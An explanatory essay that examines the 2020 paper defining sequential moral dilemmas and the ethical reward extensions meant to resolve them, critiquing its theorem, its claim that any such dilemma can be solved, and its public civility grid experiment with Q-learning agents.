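# Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Manel Rodriguez-Soto on sequential moral dilemmas

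## What is a sequential moral dilemma?

A sequential moral dilemma is a mathematical model of a situation in which several agents, each pursuing its own goal over many steps, can settle into conduct that goes against a moral value, even though all of them could have respected it. The term comes from *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, a 2020 paper by Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar for the international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS). Rodriguez-Soto was then a doctoral student at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. His co-authors were his supervisors, Rodríguez-Aguilar at the same institute and López-Sánchez at the University of Barcelona.

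Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rodriguez-Soto ask how to get a learning agent to act responsibly enough to have a place in human society. A cleaning robot that has learned only to be quick may knock over a vase that stands on the shortest route. They propose adding ethical rewards to the agent's own, but first they need to define ethical conduct for an agent that learns from numerical rewards. This takes twelve numbered definitions, and defining a sequential moral dilemma takes two more.

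### Learning agents and bad equilibria

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, sees how its surroundings have changed, and acts again. By trial and error it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that brings the most reward over time. "Over time" has an exact meaning here. The agent maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

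where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.7, the figure in the authors' own experiment, a reward loses 30% of its weight with every step of delay.

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of each next state after all the agents act, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent's rewards depend on the joint policy, which is the combination of all the agents' policies. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could get more reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Agents that learn selfishly may well settle into such an equilibrium.

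An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. This is a social dilemma, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that is worse for everyone than cooperating. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (4 is more than 3) and fear (1 is more than 0), and a game needs at least one of them to count as a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must also be better than mutual defection, being exploited, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.

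They treated cooperation as a property of policies rather than as a single move, because in real life it extends over time and comes in degrees. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, cooperative and defecting, whose long-run payoffs when played against each other satisfy the same inequalities. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and two hits take the rival out of play for a while. The researchers classified policies by how often they fired the beam. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more where apples were scarce and where a rival stayed out of play for longer.

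*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to any number of players. In its game Cleanup, five agents collect apples from a field whose growth depends on a distant aquifer. Waste builds up in the aquifer, and above a certain level no apples grow. Someone has to leave the field to clean the aquifer, but each agent does best if another agent does it. The 2020 paper uses Cleanup as its example of a sequential social dilemma, and researchers still use such games as tests, as in the evaluation suite *SocialJax* (2025).

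### Two complaints about social dilemmas

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues think these models lack an ethical dimension, for two reasons. Actions can matter as much as outcomes, because agents in a society live under norms. People also pursue outcomes that fit their society's moral values, even when other outcomes would be better for them.

The complaint about actions needs a qualification, because Leibo and colleagues did look at conduct when they counted beam shots. But a shot in Gathering matters to the dilemma only through the apples that somebody gains or loses by it. If shooting had no effect on the harvest, the inequalities would fail and there would be no dilemma, however often the players shot. A norm against hurting people, by contrast, holds whether or not the injury affects anyone's total.

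As for outcomes, Hughes and colleagues had already built agents that care about something besides their own harvest. Their agents lose reward when they do better or worse than the others. That concern is a feature of the agents, though, and the test for whether Cleanup is a dilemma still runs on apples. There is also a promise built into every social dilemma, which is that everyone gains if everyone cooperates. Moral conduct comes with no such promise. In the game that the 2020 authors use for their experiment, both agents earn slightly less of their own reward when both behave ethically than when neither does, so the game fails the very first of Leibo's inequalities. This is probably the best reason for wanting a separate concept. (The authors left the formal relation between the two kinds of dilemma for future work.)

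### Writing down a moral value

Suppose someone walking down a street finds a piece of garbage in the way, with another person close by. The quickest option is to throw the garbage aside, but it may hit the other person. A more considerate walker would take it to a bin. Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rodriguez-Soto call the value at stake civility, and they need to put it in a form that a Markov game can use.

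They begin with norms, each of which has a condition, a deontic operator and a penalty. The condition is a list of facts about the situation, written in first-order logic. The deontic operator marks an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. The penalty for violating the norm is a positive number, p. In the street example, the norm prohibits throwing garbage at another agent when the garbage is in front of you and the agent is next to you, with a penalty of p.

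This norm does not encourage putting the garbage in the bin. One could add an obligation to do so, but the authors want to allow for actions that are good to do but not bad to leave undone, which moral philosophers call supererogatory. In their view, norms set the minimum that society expects of everybody, and meeting it earns no praise. So a moral value needs a second component, a function E that takes a condition and an action and returns a number. The number is positive if the action is praiseworthy under that condition, negative if it is blameworthy, and zero if it is neutral. In the civility example, E is positive for putting the garbage in the bin, negative for throwing it at the person, and zero for everything else.

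The set of norms and the function E together make up the moral value signature. They chose the word "signature" to make clear that they were not trying to capture everything a moral value is. A consistency rule requires E to be negative for an action under any condition where a norm prohibits it, and zero or more where a norm permits or obliges it. The rule still allows two norms to oblige different actions at the same moment, since both actions can have scores of zero or more even if nobody can perform both. A later step in the definition deals with such cases.

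Two reward functions then turn the signature into scores for behaviour:

- The normative reward, RN, is minus the sum of the penalties for all the norms that an action breaks in a given state. It is never above zero.
- The evaluative reward, RE, is E where E is positive, and zero otherwise. It is never below zero.

Throwing the garbage at the person scores −p in RN and zero in RE. Taking it to the bin scores zero in RN and a positive value in RE. Pushing it aside when nobody is near scores zero in both, because the norm's condition does not hold and E is neutral.

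Because of the cut-off at zero, blame without a norm has no effect on the agent. Suppose leaving garbage on the pavement were also blameworthy under civility, with E at −1, but no norm forbade it. The agent would receive no penalty for leaving it there, since RE excludes negative scores and RN covers only norms. A designer who wants to discourage an action therefore has to prohibit it.

### Ethically-aligned policies

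RN and RE score single actions, but judging an agent requires looking at its policy. The authors therefore sum each score over time, with the same discounting as before, and set two tests.

A policy is norm-compliant if its accumulated RN is exactly zero from every state. Because RN can never be positive, later good deeds cannot cancel a violation, and a policy with even a small chance of a violation is not norm-compliant. A policy is praiseworthy if, given what the other agents are doing, it accumulates at least as much RE from every state as any other policy available to the agent. A policy is ethically aligned if it is both norm-compliant and praiseworthy, and a joint policy is ethically aligned when every agent's policy is.

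The test for praise is stricter than it sounds. RE is discounted like any other reward, so a good deed done late scores less than the same deed done early. With γ = 0.7, a walker who gets the garbage into the bin one step later than possible receives only 70% of the available praise, and therefore isn't praiseworthy in the technical sense, even if the delay was only to tie a shoelace.

Some games have no ethically-aligned policy. The authors give a trivial example, a game with one state and one action, where that action breaks a norm. They call a game ethically attainable, with respect to a signature, if at least one ethically-aligned joint policy exists in it. With that they can state the main definition. A Markov game is a sequential moral dilemma with respect to a moral value when

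1. at least one of its Nash equilibria is not ethically aligned, and
2. the game is ethically attainable.

The street is a sequential moral dilemma if throwing the garbage aside is the quickest way for walkers to get where they are going. Two walkers who care only about speed will both do it, and neither gains by being the only one to stop for the bin, so this is an equilibrium that is not ethically aligned. But they could both use the bin. The authors count the dilemma as solved when the agents learn an ethically aligned equilibrium.

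Informally, a sequential moral dilemma is a game in which agents who follow their own interests end up behaving unethically. The formal definition is weaker. It requires only that one unethical equilibrium exists, and there may be ethical equilibria too. Agents don't even need to gain anything by behaving unethically. If they had no goals of their own, so that their individual reward R0 was zero everywhere, no agent could gain by changing its policy, and every joint policy would be an equilibrium, including the unethical ones. For someone designing an environment, this is arguably the right definition, since an agent that harms people because it has no reason not to is also a problem. But it means that "self-interest against morality" describes the typical case, not every case.

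### What philosophers mean by a moral dilemma

Philosophers usually use "moral dilemma" in a different sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the agent in a moral dilemma is required to do each of two actions and can do either, but cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Standard examples are Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who feels equally bound to fight the German occupiers and to stay with his mother, and the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a concentration camp guard forces to choose which of her two children will die. Plato asks whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. Most readers see a conflict there but no genuine dilemma, because preventing harm clearly comes first.

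By this standard, the walker with the garbage has no dilemma, because the duty to be civil conflicts only with a wish to arrive sooner. The word "dilemma" in the 2020 paper comes from "social dilemma", where it never meant a clash of duties.

Ethical attainability goes further and excludes the philosophers' cases. If two norms of a signature require incompatible actions in some state, no policy is norm-compliant from that state, so no ethically-aligned policy exists and the game is not a sequential moral dilemma. The same happens when two agents have duties that they cannot both fulfil, because attainability requires a single joint policy in which every agent succeeds. Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), connects this kind of assumption with the principle that "ought" implies "can", so one may demand ethical behaviour of an agent only where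 such behaviour is possible. Opponents of moral dilemmas use the same principle to argue that there are none, since the student cannot do both things together and therefore cannot be obliged to.

The exclusion is deliberate, at least in the later work. In the thesis, Rodríguez Soto and his co-authors set genuine dilemmas aside with an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: where there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. That may be acceptable for Sartre's student, but the definition also excludes cases that hardly anyone would find difficult. Suppose the bin is directly behind the other person, and the fastest way to collect the praise is to throw the garbage at them and then push it on into the bin. A walker who waits until the person has moved breaks no norm but collects the praise later, and so collects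 less of it. Most people would say that the walker should wait. But the authors take the maximum of praise, as RE counts it, over all policies, including those that break norms. The walker who waits therefore falls short of the maximum, and the one who throws breaks a norm, so no policy is ethically aligned and the game falls outside the definition. Since both tests apply from every state, one such state anywhere in a game is enough to exclude it.

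The definition also covers only one moral value, with one signature, at a time. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) later addressed several values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*.

### Why not 95%?

Rodríguez Soto's thesis defines an ethical policy as one that accumulates the most ethical reward possible. He raises the objection that nobody holds people to this standard, and asks why a policy that obtains 95% of the total should not count as ethical. He replies that if the missing 5% consists of optional good deeds, the designer should have left them out of the formal statement of the value or given them no reward. An agent that skips them would then obtain 100%.

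This reply works for some cases. If using the bin is optional, the designer can set its score to zero, and then a walker who pushes the garbage aside without hurting anyone is fully aligned with civility. But the 2020 paper introduced the evaluative component, E, because norms could not express actions that are good to do and not bad to leave undone. Under the reply, the agent has to do anything with a positive score, at every opportunity and as early as possible. The designer therefore cannot specify that the agent should use the bin most of the time and deserves credit when it does. The reply also doesn't help the walker with the shoelace, who did the good deed one step late.

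In a footnote elsewhere in the thesis, Rodríguez Soto and his co-authors defend the strict definition differently. They grant that it seems too restrictive, but ask readers to accept it for the sake of a theoretical guarantee, much as game theorists assume that rational players always maximise their utility. This defence is fairer because it relies on what a proof needs rather than on a claim about the nature of ethics.

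It leaves open whether the sacrifice has to be so large. "95%" could mean skipping one good deed in twenty, or doing every good deed and occasionally hitting someone with garbage, and only the first sounds tolerable. The 2020 definition tests norms and praise separately, so one could relax the requirement for praise and still allow no violations. Rodríguez Soto does not do this in the thesis. He calls the definition "albeit restrictive, … formally precise", and leaves a more relaxed one for future work.

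## How can changing the rewards remove the dilemma, and what does the proof show?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take their remedy from research on social dilemmas. The sociologist Peter Kollock sorted solutions to social dilemmas into three kinds. Motivational solutions rely on players who care at least a little about how the others fare, like the agents in Cleanup that dislike inequality. Strategic solutions assume selfish players and leave the game as it is, but make cooperation benefit each player, for instance because the same two players keep meeting and reciprocate each other's actions. Structural solutions change the rules of the game, for example by fining players who defect.

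The authors choose a structural solution. They assume that the agents learn with some standard algorithm, which leaves the rewards to change, and their only other justification is that this is a starting point. Their own example suggests a better argument. Reciprocity works when both players gain from cooperating, and in a sequential moral dilemma they may not. In the street game, an agent that behaves ethically helps the other but gives up more reward than the other gains, so trading such favours would leave both worse off. The agents therefore have to care about civility themselves, or somebody has to reward them for it.

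### Why design the environment?

In his thesis, Rodríguez Soto argues at more length for changing the environment. Most researchers who use reinforcement learning to make agents behave ethically focus on the agent. They give it an ethical reward alongside its own, so it needs a more complicated algorithm to handle both. They also have to assume that the agent will take the ethical reward into account and that they control how it learns, which isn't true of an agent that somebody else has built. If the designer instead arranges the environment so that ethical conduct also brings the most reward, the agent only has to pursue reward as it would anyway. It can do this with even the simplest algorithms, which keep a table with a value for each action in each state.

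Besides Kollock, Rodríguez Soto credits mechanism design, a branch of game theory. A mechanism designer takes people's preferences as given and sets incentives so that their selfish choices lead to a socially desired result, much as an auctioneer sets the rules of bidding.

Outsiders can change the rewards of someone else's learning agent only through whoever trains it, though. An auctioneer can influence bidders by charging money, which they already care about, but a learning agent's reward is a number set by whoever runs the training program. A city council can't subtract 10 from the reward of a delivery company's robot. It can fine the company, but this helps only if the company includes the fine in the robot's reward during training.

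For the same reason, structural and motivational solutions are hard to tell apart here. Hughes and colleagues also added a term to the reward to make their agents averse to inequality. The formula looks the same whether the designer has changed the agent's world or its character, and the 2020 paper describes agents trained on the new rewards as having "internalised" the moral value.

### From rewards to equilibria

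The change itself is short. In what the authors call the ethical extension of a game, each agent's reward becomes

R = R0 + RN + RE

where R0 is its individual reward, RN the (negative) normative reward and RE the (positive) evaluative reward. The states, the actions and their effects stay the same. Because discounted sums add up, the agent's long-run total also splits into an individual, a normative and an evaluative part.

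Whether this helps depends on the size of the numbers, since an agent will accept a penalty that is smaller than its gain from the violation. The authors therefore look for rewards under which every Nash equilibrium is ethically aligned. A finite Markov game always has at least one Nash equilibrium (they cite a 1964 theorem by A. M. Fink), so if no unethical joint policy can be an equilibrium, an ethical one must exist, and they don't have to construct it.

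Write Vₛ(π, σ) for the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards when it follows policy π and the others follow σ. Lemma 1 is then as follows. Suppose that whenever an agent's policy π is not ethically aligned, whatever the others' σ, the agent has an aligned policy π* with

Vₛ(π*, σ) > Vₛ(π, σ)

in at least one state s. Then every Nash equilibrium is ethically aligned. The proof takes one line. In an equilibrium each agent does as well as it can from every state, so a single state from which it could do better is enough to rule the equilibrium out.

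Theorem 1 applies the lemma to the extended game. If the condition holds there, the extension is no longer a sequential moral dilemma. Corollary 1 fixes the state in which to compare the two policies as the initial state, s₀. Corollary 2, which the authors present as their actual solution, replaces the many comparisons with a single one for each agent:

min V₀(best aligned reply to σ, σ) > max V₀(π, σ)

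The minimum on the left runs over everything the others might do, so the left side is the reward the agent gets from its best ethically aligned policy when the others act in the way that is worst for it. The maximum on the right runs over the agent's non-aligned policies and everything the others might do, so the right side is the most reward the agent could get by acting unethically. If the left side is greater, the agent's best ethically aligned policy earns more reward than any non-aligned policy, whatever the others do.

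A game with a single move shows how much this demands. (The game is made up for the purpose and does not come from the paper.) Player L chooses between a permitted action E and a forbidden action U, and player R chooses between a and b, neither of which has any moral significance. R always gets 1 for a and 0 for b. L's payoffs, before any penalty, are:

| | R plays a | R plays b |
|---|---|---|
| L plays E | 2 | 0 |
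| L plays U | 3 | 4 |

R will play a, and L will respond with U, so the only equilibrium breaks the norm. If U carries a penalty p and L and R each simply pick an action, an aligned L gets at least 0 (E against b), and a non-aligned L gets at most 4 − p (U against b). Corollary 2 therefore requires a penalty above 4. But R never has a reason to play b. Against a, L gets 2 from E and 3 − p from U, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

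Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that Corollary 2 is more demanding than necessary, but accept this because it leaves only one inequality to check. They also acknowledge that checking it can take a lot of computation in larger games. Even counting only policies without randomness, which assign one action to each state, a game with six actions and 20 states has more than three quadrillion. There may be much faster methods than going through them all, but the authors give no procedure and leave the complexity of their solution for future work.

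### Sufficient but not necessary

In the abstract of the 2020 paper, the authors say they give "necessary and sufficient conditions for agents to learn to behave ethically". After Theorem 1, they add that an extension solves the dilemma "if and only if" being ethical brings a surplus of reward. But in Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 they state and prove only that this surplus is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

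The "only if" part is false, as the game above shows. With a penalty of 2, L gets 1 from U against a and 2 from U against b, while E still gives 2 and 0. R plays a whatever L does, so L's best response is E. This makes (E, a) the only equilibrium and removes the dilemma. But the condition in Theorem 1 also covers the joint policy (U, b), where L is not aligned and gets 2 but would get 0 by switching to E. The condition therefore fails even though the extension has solved the problem.

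The theorem goes wrong because its condition requires the misbehaving agent to be the one who gains by abandoning each unethical joint policy. At (U, b), R is the one who gains. Letting any agent be the one who gains, by changing to any policy, would repair the theorem and make the condition both necessary and sufficient. But the theorem would then be nearly empty, because the condition would just mean that no unethical joint policy is an equilibrium.

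The word "learn" also overstates the theorem, which is about equilibria and not how agents reach them. When two agents learn at the same time, each keeps changing the situation the other is adapting to, and the authors do not prove that their policies will converge. Rodríguez Soto notes in his thesis that, even for a single agent, his guarantees assume a learning algorithm that is certain to find the best policy, which no deep reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to do.

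### Can any dilemma be solved?

The authors conclude from Corollary 2 that "any SMD can be solved" (SMD means sequential moral dilemma) just by choosing penalties and rewards that satisfy the inequality. But Corollary 2 only establishes what follows if the inequality holds, so their conclusion also requires a proof that suitable values always exist. The difficulties below follow from the paper's own definitions rather than from any published criticism.

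First, policies may be random, and even a tiny chance of breaking a norm keeps a policy from being aligned. Suppose the penalty on U is 1,000, and L plays U once in a thousand times and E otherwise. Against a, L gets about 1 on average. The left side of Corollary 2 is still 0, from E against b, so the inequality fails. If the penalty is a million, L can play U once in a million times, with the same result. A policy that isn't aligned can be as close as one likes to one that is, and so can its total reward, so no penalty, however large, can create the gap that Corollary 2 requires.

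This doesn't affect the argument that uses Lemma 1, because it compares policies with the others' behaviour held fixed. Against a, L gets about 1 if it misbehaves once in a thousand times and 2 if it never does. The lemma requires only that the second number be larger, by any margin. Corollary 2 does hold in this game if we compare only deterministic policies, which never randomise. U is then L's only non-aligned policy, and any penalty above 4 is enough.

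Considering only deterministic policies doesn't help with the second difficulty. An ethically-aligned policy has to be faultless from every state, but Corollaries 1 and 2 compare rewards only from the initial one. Suppose a walker's policy is to put the garbage in the bin as soon as it appears, but to throw it at somebody if it ever appears again further down the street. Binned garbage never reappears, so the walker never throws it. The policy isn't aligned, yet from the initial state it earns exactly as much as the same policy without the throwing, so the strict inequality fails again, whatever the penalty.

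Lemma 1 also handles this case, since the comparison can be made in the state further down the street, where the walker would lose a lot by throwing. The problem arises in Corollary 1, which relies on the argument that because Theorem 1 doesn't specify the state, one can assume the inequality must hold at the initial state in particular. But a difference in some state need not appear in the initial one, and for this walker it doesn't.

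For a moral value that consists only of norms, the claim is true all the same, and one can prove it from Lemma 1. If γ is below 1, it is enough to set every penalty above

(highest R0 − lowest R0) / (1 − γ)

which is the most that an agent could ever gain in individual reward by behaving one way rather than another. With γ = 0.7, that is about 3.3 times the range of R0. Breaking a norm is then never worthwhile in any state, whether or not the agent expects to get there. An agent that breaks it with a tiny probability pays only a tiny expected penalty, but its expected gain shrinks in the same proportion.

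The claim itself fails for praise, because an agent's chance to do a good deed can depend on what the others do. Suppose the bin stands in a yard behind a gate. A walker who finds some garbage either takes it to the gate or leaves it and walks on. At the same moment, a keeper decides whether to open the gate. No norm obliges the walker to do anything, but using the bin is praiseworthy. Walking on is worth 1 to the walker. Going to the gate is worth 0, but if the gate is open, the walker can use the bin and collect praise worth v (after discounting). The keeper likes the gate open but doesn't want garbage in the yard, and so gets 1 for opening it when the walker walks on, 1 for keeping it shut when the walker comes, and 0 otherwise.

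Without the praise, the walker walks on and the keeper opens the gate. That equilibrium isn't aligned, because the walker passes up a good deed. An aligned joint policy does exist, in which the walker comes and the keeper opens the gate, so this is a sequential moral dilemma.

The old equilibrium remains as v rises to 1. Above that, if the walker were sure to come, the keeper would shut the gate. With the gate shut, the walker would walk on, so the keeper would open it, and then the walker would come. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The keeper opens the gate with probability 1/v, and the walker comes half the time. (Coming is then worth v × 1/v = 1, the same as walking on.) The walker still gives up a chance of praise half the time. Raising v from 10 to 1,000 makes the keeper open the gate less often but doesn't change how often the walker comes. The designer could forbid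 walking on, but that would turn a good deed into a duty, which is a different moral value.

With only one agent, there is no keeper to react. For that case, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) that large enough ethical rewards always exist if an ethical policy does. In the same paper, they list their own 2020 paper among methods that add ethical rewards to individual ones, and write that they know of no study of this kind with theoretical guarantees that agents will learn to behave ethically. Their 2023 paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, still described guaranteeing this for all the agents in a system as "an open problem".

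## What did the agents learn in the public civility game?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their solution in the public civility game, a small grid version of the street in their running example. Two agents, L (left) and R (right), each walk to their own goal every day. A piece of garbage lies in one of six cells, chosen at random. At each time step, an agent picks one of six actions: move forward, left or right, or, if the garbage is directly in front of it, push the garbage in one of those directions. The agents can't share a cell. A day ends when both have arrived, or after 20 time steps.

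An agent's individual reward is 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every tick it spends anywhere else. It loses another 3 if the garbage lands on it, but there is no penalty for hitting the other agent with the garbage.

The authors describe three ways to deal with garbage that blocks the path:

- The unethical policy pushes it out of the way at once, even if it hits the other agent.
- The regimented policy waits until the other agent is no longer nearby and then pushes it aside. This respects the norm against throwing garbage at people but earns no praise.
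- The ethical policy pushes it all the way to the nearest wastebasket.

### Crime pays, even when everyone commits it

The authors calculated what the ethical and unethical policies earn against each other before adding any ethical rewards. They discounted the payoffs with γ = 0.7 and averaged them over the six positions of the garbage. L's payoff comes first.

| | R is ethical | R is unethical |
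|---|---|---|
| L is ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| L is unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

If R is ethical, L gets 6.38 from unethical conduct and 5.30 from ethical conduct. If R is unethical, L gets 5.45 from unethical conduct and 4.37 from ethical conduct. Unethical conduct is better for L by 1.08 in both cases, so it dominates, and the only equilibrium between these two policies is for both agents to be unethical.

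When both agents are unethical, each gets 5.45, against 5.30 if both had been ethical, so they have no reason to regret the outcome as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would. An agent that turns unethical gains 1.08 and lowers the other's payoff by 0.93, so the total rises each time an agent does this, from 10.60 to 10.75 to 10.90. The game therefore also fails another of the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues, since two ethical agents have a lower combined payoff than one ethical and one unethical agent. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs Deadlock and mostly find it dull, because acting in self-interest also benefits both players. The equilibrium is bad because people get hit with garbage and the street stays dirty.

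It seems odd that throwing garbage at each other should be good for both agents. The explanation is the discounting. With nothing in the way, an agent reaches its goal on the third tick and earns

−1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.10

A single push delays the agent by one tick and lowers its total from 8.10 to 4.67. That loss of 3.43 is more than the 3 it would lose by being hit. Most of the payoff table follows from similar sums. The garbage blocks an agent's own path in half of the starting positions, so an unethical agent that nobody hits averages 6.38, the mean of 8.10 and 4.67. An ethical agent needs one, two or three pushes to get the garbage to the bin, and earns 4.67, 2.27 or 0.59 respectively. Including the half of starting positions where its path is clear, it averages 5.30.

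The result also depends on how much damage a hit does. If the whole 0.93 comes from hits, raising the damage from 3 to 4 would raise that figure to 1.24, and the game would become an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The authors reasonably say that other reward formulas "may be perfectly valid as well", but whether the agents have a common interest in civility depends on this kind of choice.

### Choosing the penalty and the reward

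To set the ethical rewards, the authors use Corollary 2, which compares an ethical agent's worst case (4.37 in the payoff table) with an unethical agent's best case (6.38). The ethical rewards have to make up the difference, 2.01. (The actual temptation is only 1.08. Corollary 2 asks for more because the two agents it compares have different neighbours.)

They chose a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the wastebasket, and noted that infinitely many other values would satisfy the inequality.

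Both numbers look larger than necessary next to 2.01 because the payoff table omits the regimented policy. A regimented agent breaks no norm and so never incurs the penalty. Only the reward can give it a reason to walk to the bin, and discounting shrinks that reward. In the single-agent version of the game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2021, where L starts with the garbage directly in front of it, the reward of 10 is worth only 2.40 by the time L collects it. If a designer had chosen 5 for both numbers based on the gap of 2.01, the agent in that version would have hurt nobody but left the garbage on the ground.

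### Three scenarios

The agents learn by Q-learning, one of the oldest of the simple algorithms that keep a table of values. After every action an agent corrects its estimate of the long-run reward for that action in that state, moving it towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the state it has reached:

new Q = old Q + α (reward + γ · best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α was 0.5, so each update moved the agent's old estimate halfway toward the new one. During training, an agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, in case another action was better.

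The researchers trained the agents in three versions of the game. In the unethical scenario they receive only their individual reward. The regimented scenario adds the penalty, and the ethical scenario adds both the penalty and the reward for using the bin. Each run had 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes, and the researchers did 300 runs per scenario. After training, the agents behaved as follows:

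| Scenario | Ticks to reach the goal | Episodes in which an agent is hit | Garbage in the bin | Garbage pushed aside | Garbage still in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Regimented | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ethical | 4.08 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With both ethical rewards in place, the agents never hit each other and always used the bin, as the authors wanted. They reached their goals only 0.40 ticks later than the unethical agents.

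The regimented scenario is the most informative of the three, because it separates the effect of the norm from the effect of the praise. The penalty alone ends the violence and accounts for 0.37 of the 0.40 ticks of delay. Adding the praise raises the share of garbage in the bin from 45% to 100% and adds another 0.03 ticks, well within the reported variation of 0.1. Going by the authors' numbers, almost all the extra time in the ethical scenario comes from not hitting anybody, although they attribute it to tidying up the street.

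A regimented agent neither gains nor loses by using the bin, and the garbage ends up at the side of the street exactly as often as in the bin, so the 45% isn't a sign of partial civility. Some garbage reaches the bin by accident even in the unethical scenario.

The authors compare the unethical scenario to the state of nature in political philosophy and the ethical one to a society under a social contract. The comparison is a little awkward because L and R would prefer to stay in the unethical scenario. In Hobbes, people have a reason to leave the state of nature, because life there is bad for everybody, including the strong.

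### What the reward curves show

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also plotted the total reward that L collected per episode during training. In the unethical scenario it levels off at around 15, and the regimented curve is almost the same. In the ethical scenario it reaches about 21.

Most of the ethical agents' apparent advantage comes from the reward that the designers added. L gets 10 for using the bin when the garbage is on its side, which happens on half of the days, so this adds 5 on average. Without that reward, the ethical curve would be at about 16.

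That is still slightly more than 15, although mutual ethical conduct earns slightly less in the payoff table. The results differ because the curves add up rewards without discounting. An extra tick then lowers an agent's total by 1 rather than 3.43, so the ethical agents lose 0.40 by being slower, but nobody hits them. If each violent episode in the unethical scenario has one victim who is hit once, an agent there loses about 0.95 per episode to hits. On that assumption, ethical conduct leaves both agents about half a point better off without discounting. Whether civility benefits them therefore depends on how heavily they discount later rewards. They try to maximise the discounted total, and at γ = 0.7 they discount heavily enough that ethical conduct leaves them 0.15 worse off.

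### Did the agents reach an equilibrium?

The authors infer from the curves that the agents reached a Nash equilibrium in every scenario, since "all the curves stabilise at the highest possible reward values". A flat curve is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that the agents have stopped improving, and they may be stuck. The guarantees for Q-learning don't cover two agents that learn at once. As Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one can treat other agents as part of the environment only while their policies are frozen. Also, "uncoupled" learning, in which no agent takes account of the others' rewards, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general classes of games, a result that *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) attributes to Hart and Mas-Colell.

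Besides the curve's flatness, the authors can point to their calculation that an agent that uses the bin should average 21 in the ethical scenario, which is where the curve settles. But this calculation assumes that the agent behaves ethically, so it can't show that no other behaviour would earn a higher reward. It also seems to be off by one. By the reward formula in the paper, a walk of three ticks earns −1, −1 and 20, which is 18, while the authors count 17. Their payoff table agrees with 18, and the ethical average would then be 22. The random moves during training could easily explain why the curve stays a little below that.

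The authors don't report a direct test, which would be to freeze R's learned policy, compute L's best reply, and check whether L could gain by switching to it. This would need little computation because a state consists of three positions on a small grid.

It would probably have confirmed their conclusion, at least for the unethical scenario. Agents have trouble learning together when the best action depends on what the others are about to do. Of the two policies in the payoff table, the unethical one is better by 1.08 against either kind of neighbour, so an agent can learn to prefer it without predicting what the other will do.

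### One street

The researchers tried one pair of values for the penalty and the reward, on one grid with two agents and one moral value. Rodríguez Soto later described the game as "a small toy environment" and its ethical rewards as hand-crafted. The experiment adds to the theorem by showing that two simple learners can arrive at ethical conduct in practice. But because it tested only one setting, the results don't show how large the rewards had to be, or how the agents would have behaved if the rewards had been too small.

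Looking only at the starting positions makes a wrong guess more likely. The payoff table averages over six of them, although the authors' method treats each one as a separate game. An ethical agent gives up 1.08 of its own reward on average, but it gives up 4.08 when the bin is three pushes away (0.59 instead of 4.67). An agent may also reach states that are harder still. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an example from another small grid, where a robot has to deliver a package and also rescue people who fall into the water. Its author used the method from the 2021 paper to calculate how heavily the ethical rewards must count against the reward for delivery. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always started from the same place, but good conduct from every state required a weight of 3.56. The most demanding case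 was a robot that was about to complete its delivery and had to turn back for somebody in the water.

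## How did the 2020 paper lead to the later work on multi-objective reinforcement learning?

In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claimed that any sequential moral dilemma can be solved, using a linear method that multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In 2021, they wrote that they knew of no guarantee for such methods, but didn't explain whether their earlier claim still held. The two statements can just about be reconciled, since suitable rewards might exist without anybody knowing how to find them. But the main theorem of the 2021 paper is also about existence, for a single agent. A single agent is a Markov game with one player, so the 2020 claim would have covered most of this theorem already if they had still considered it proved.

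### Two tasks instead of one

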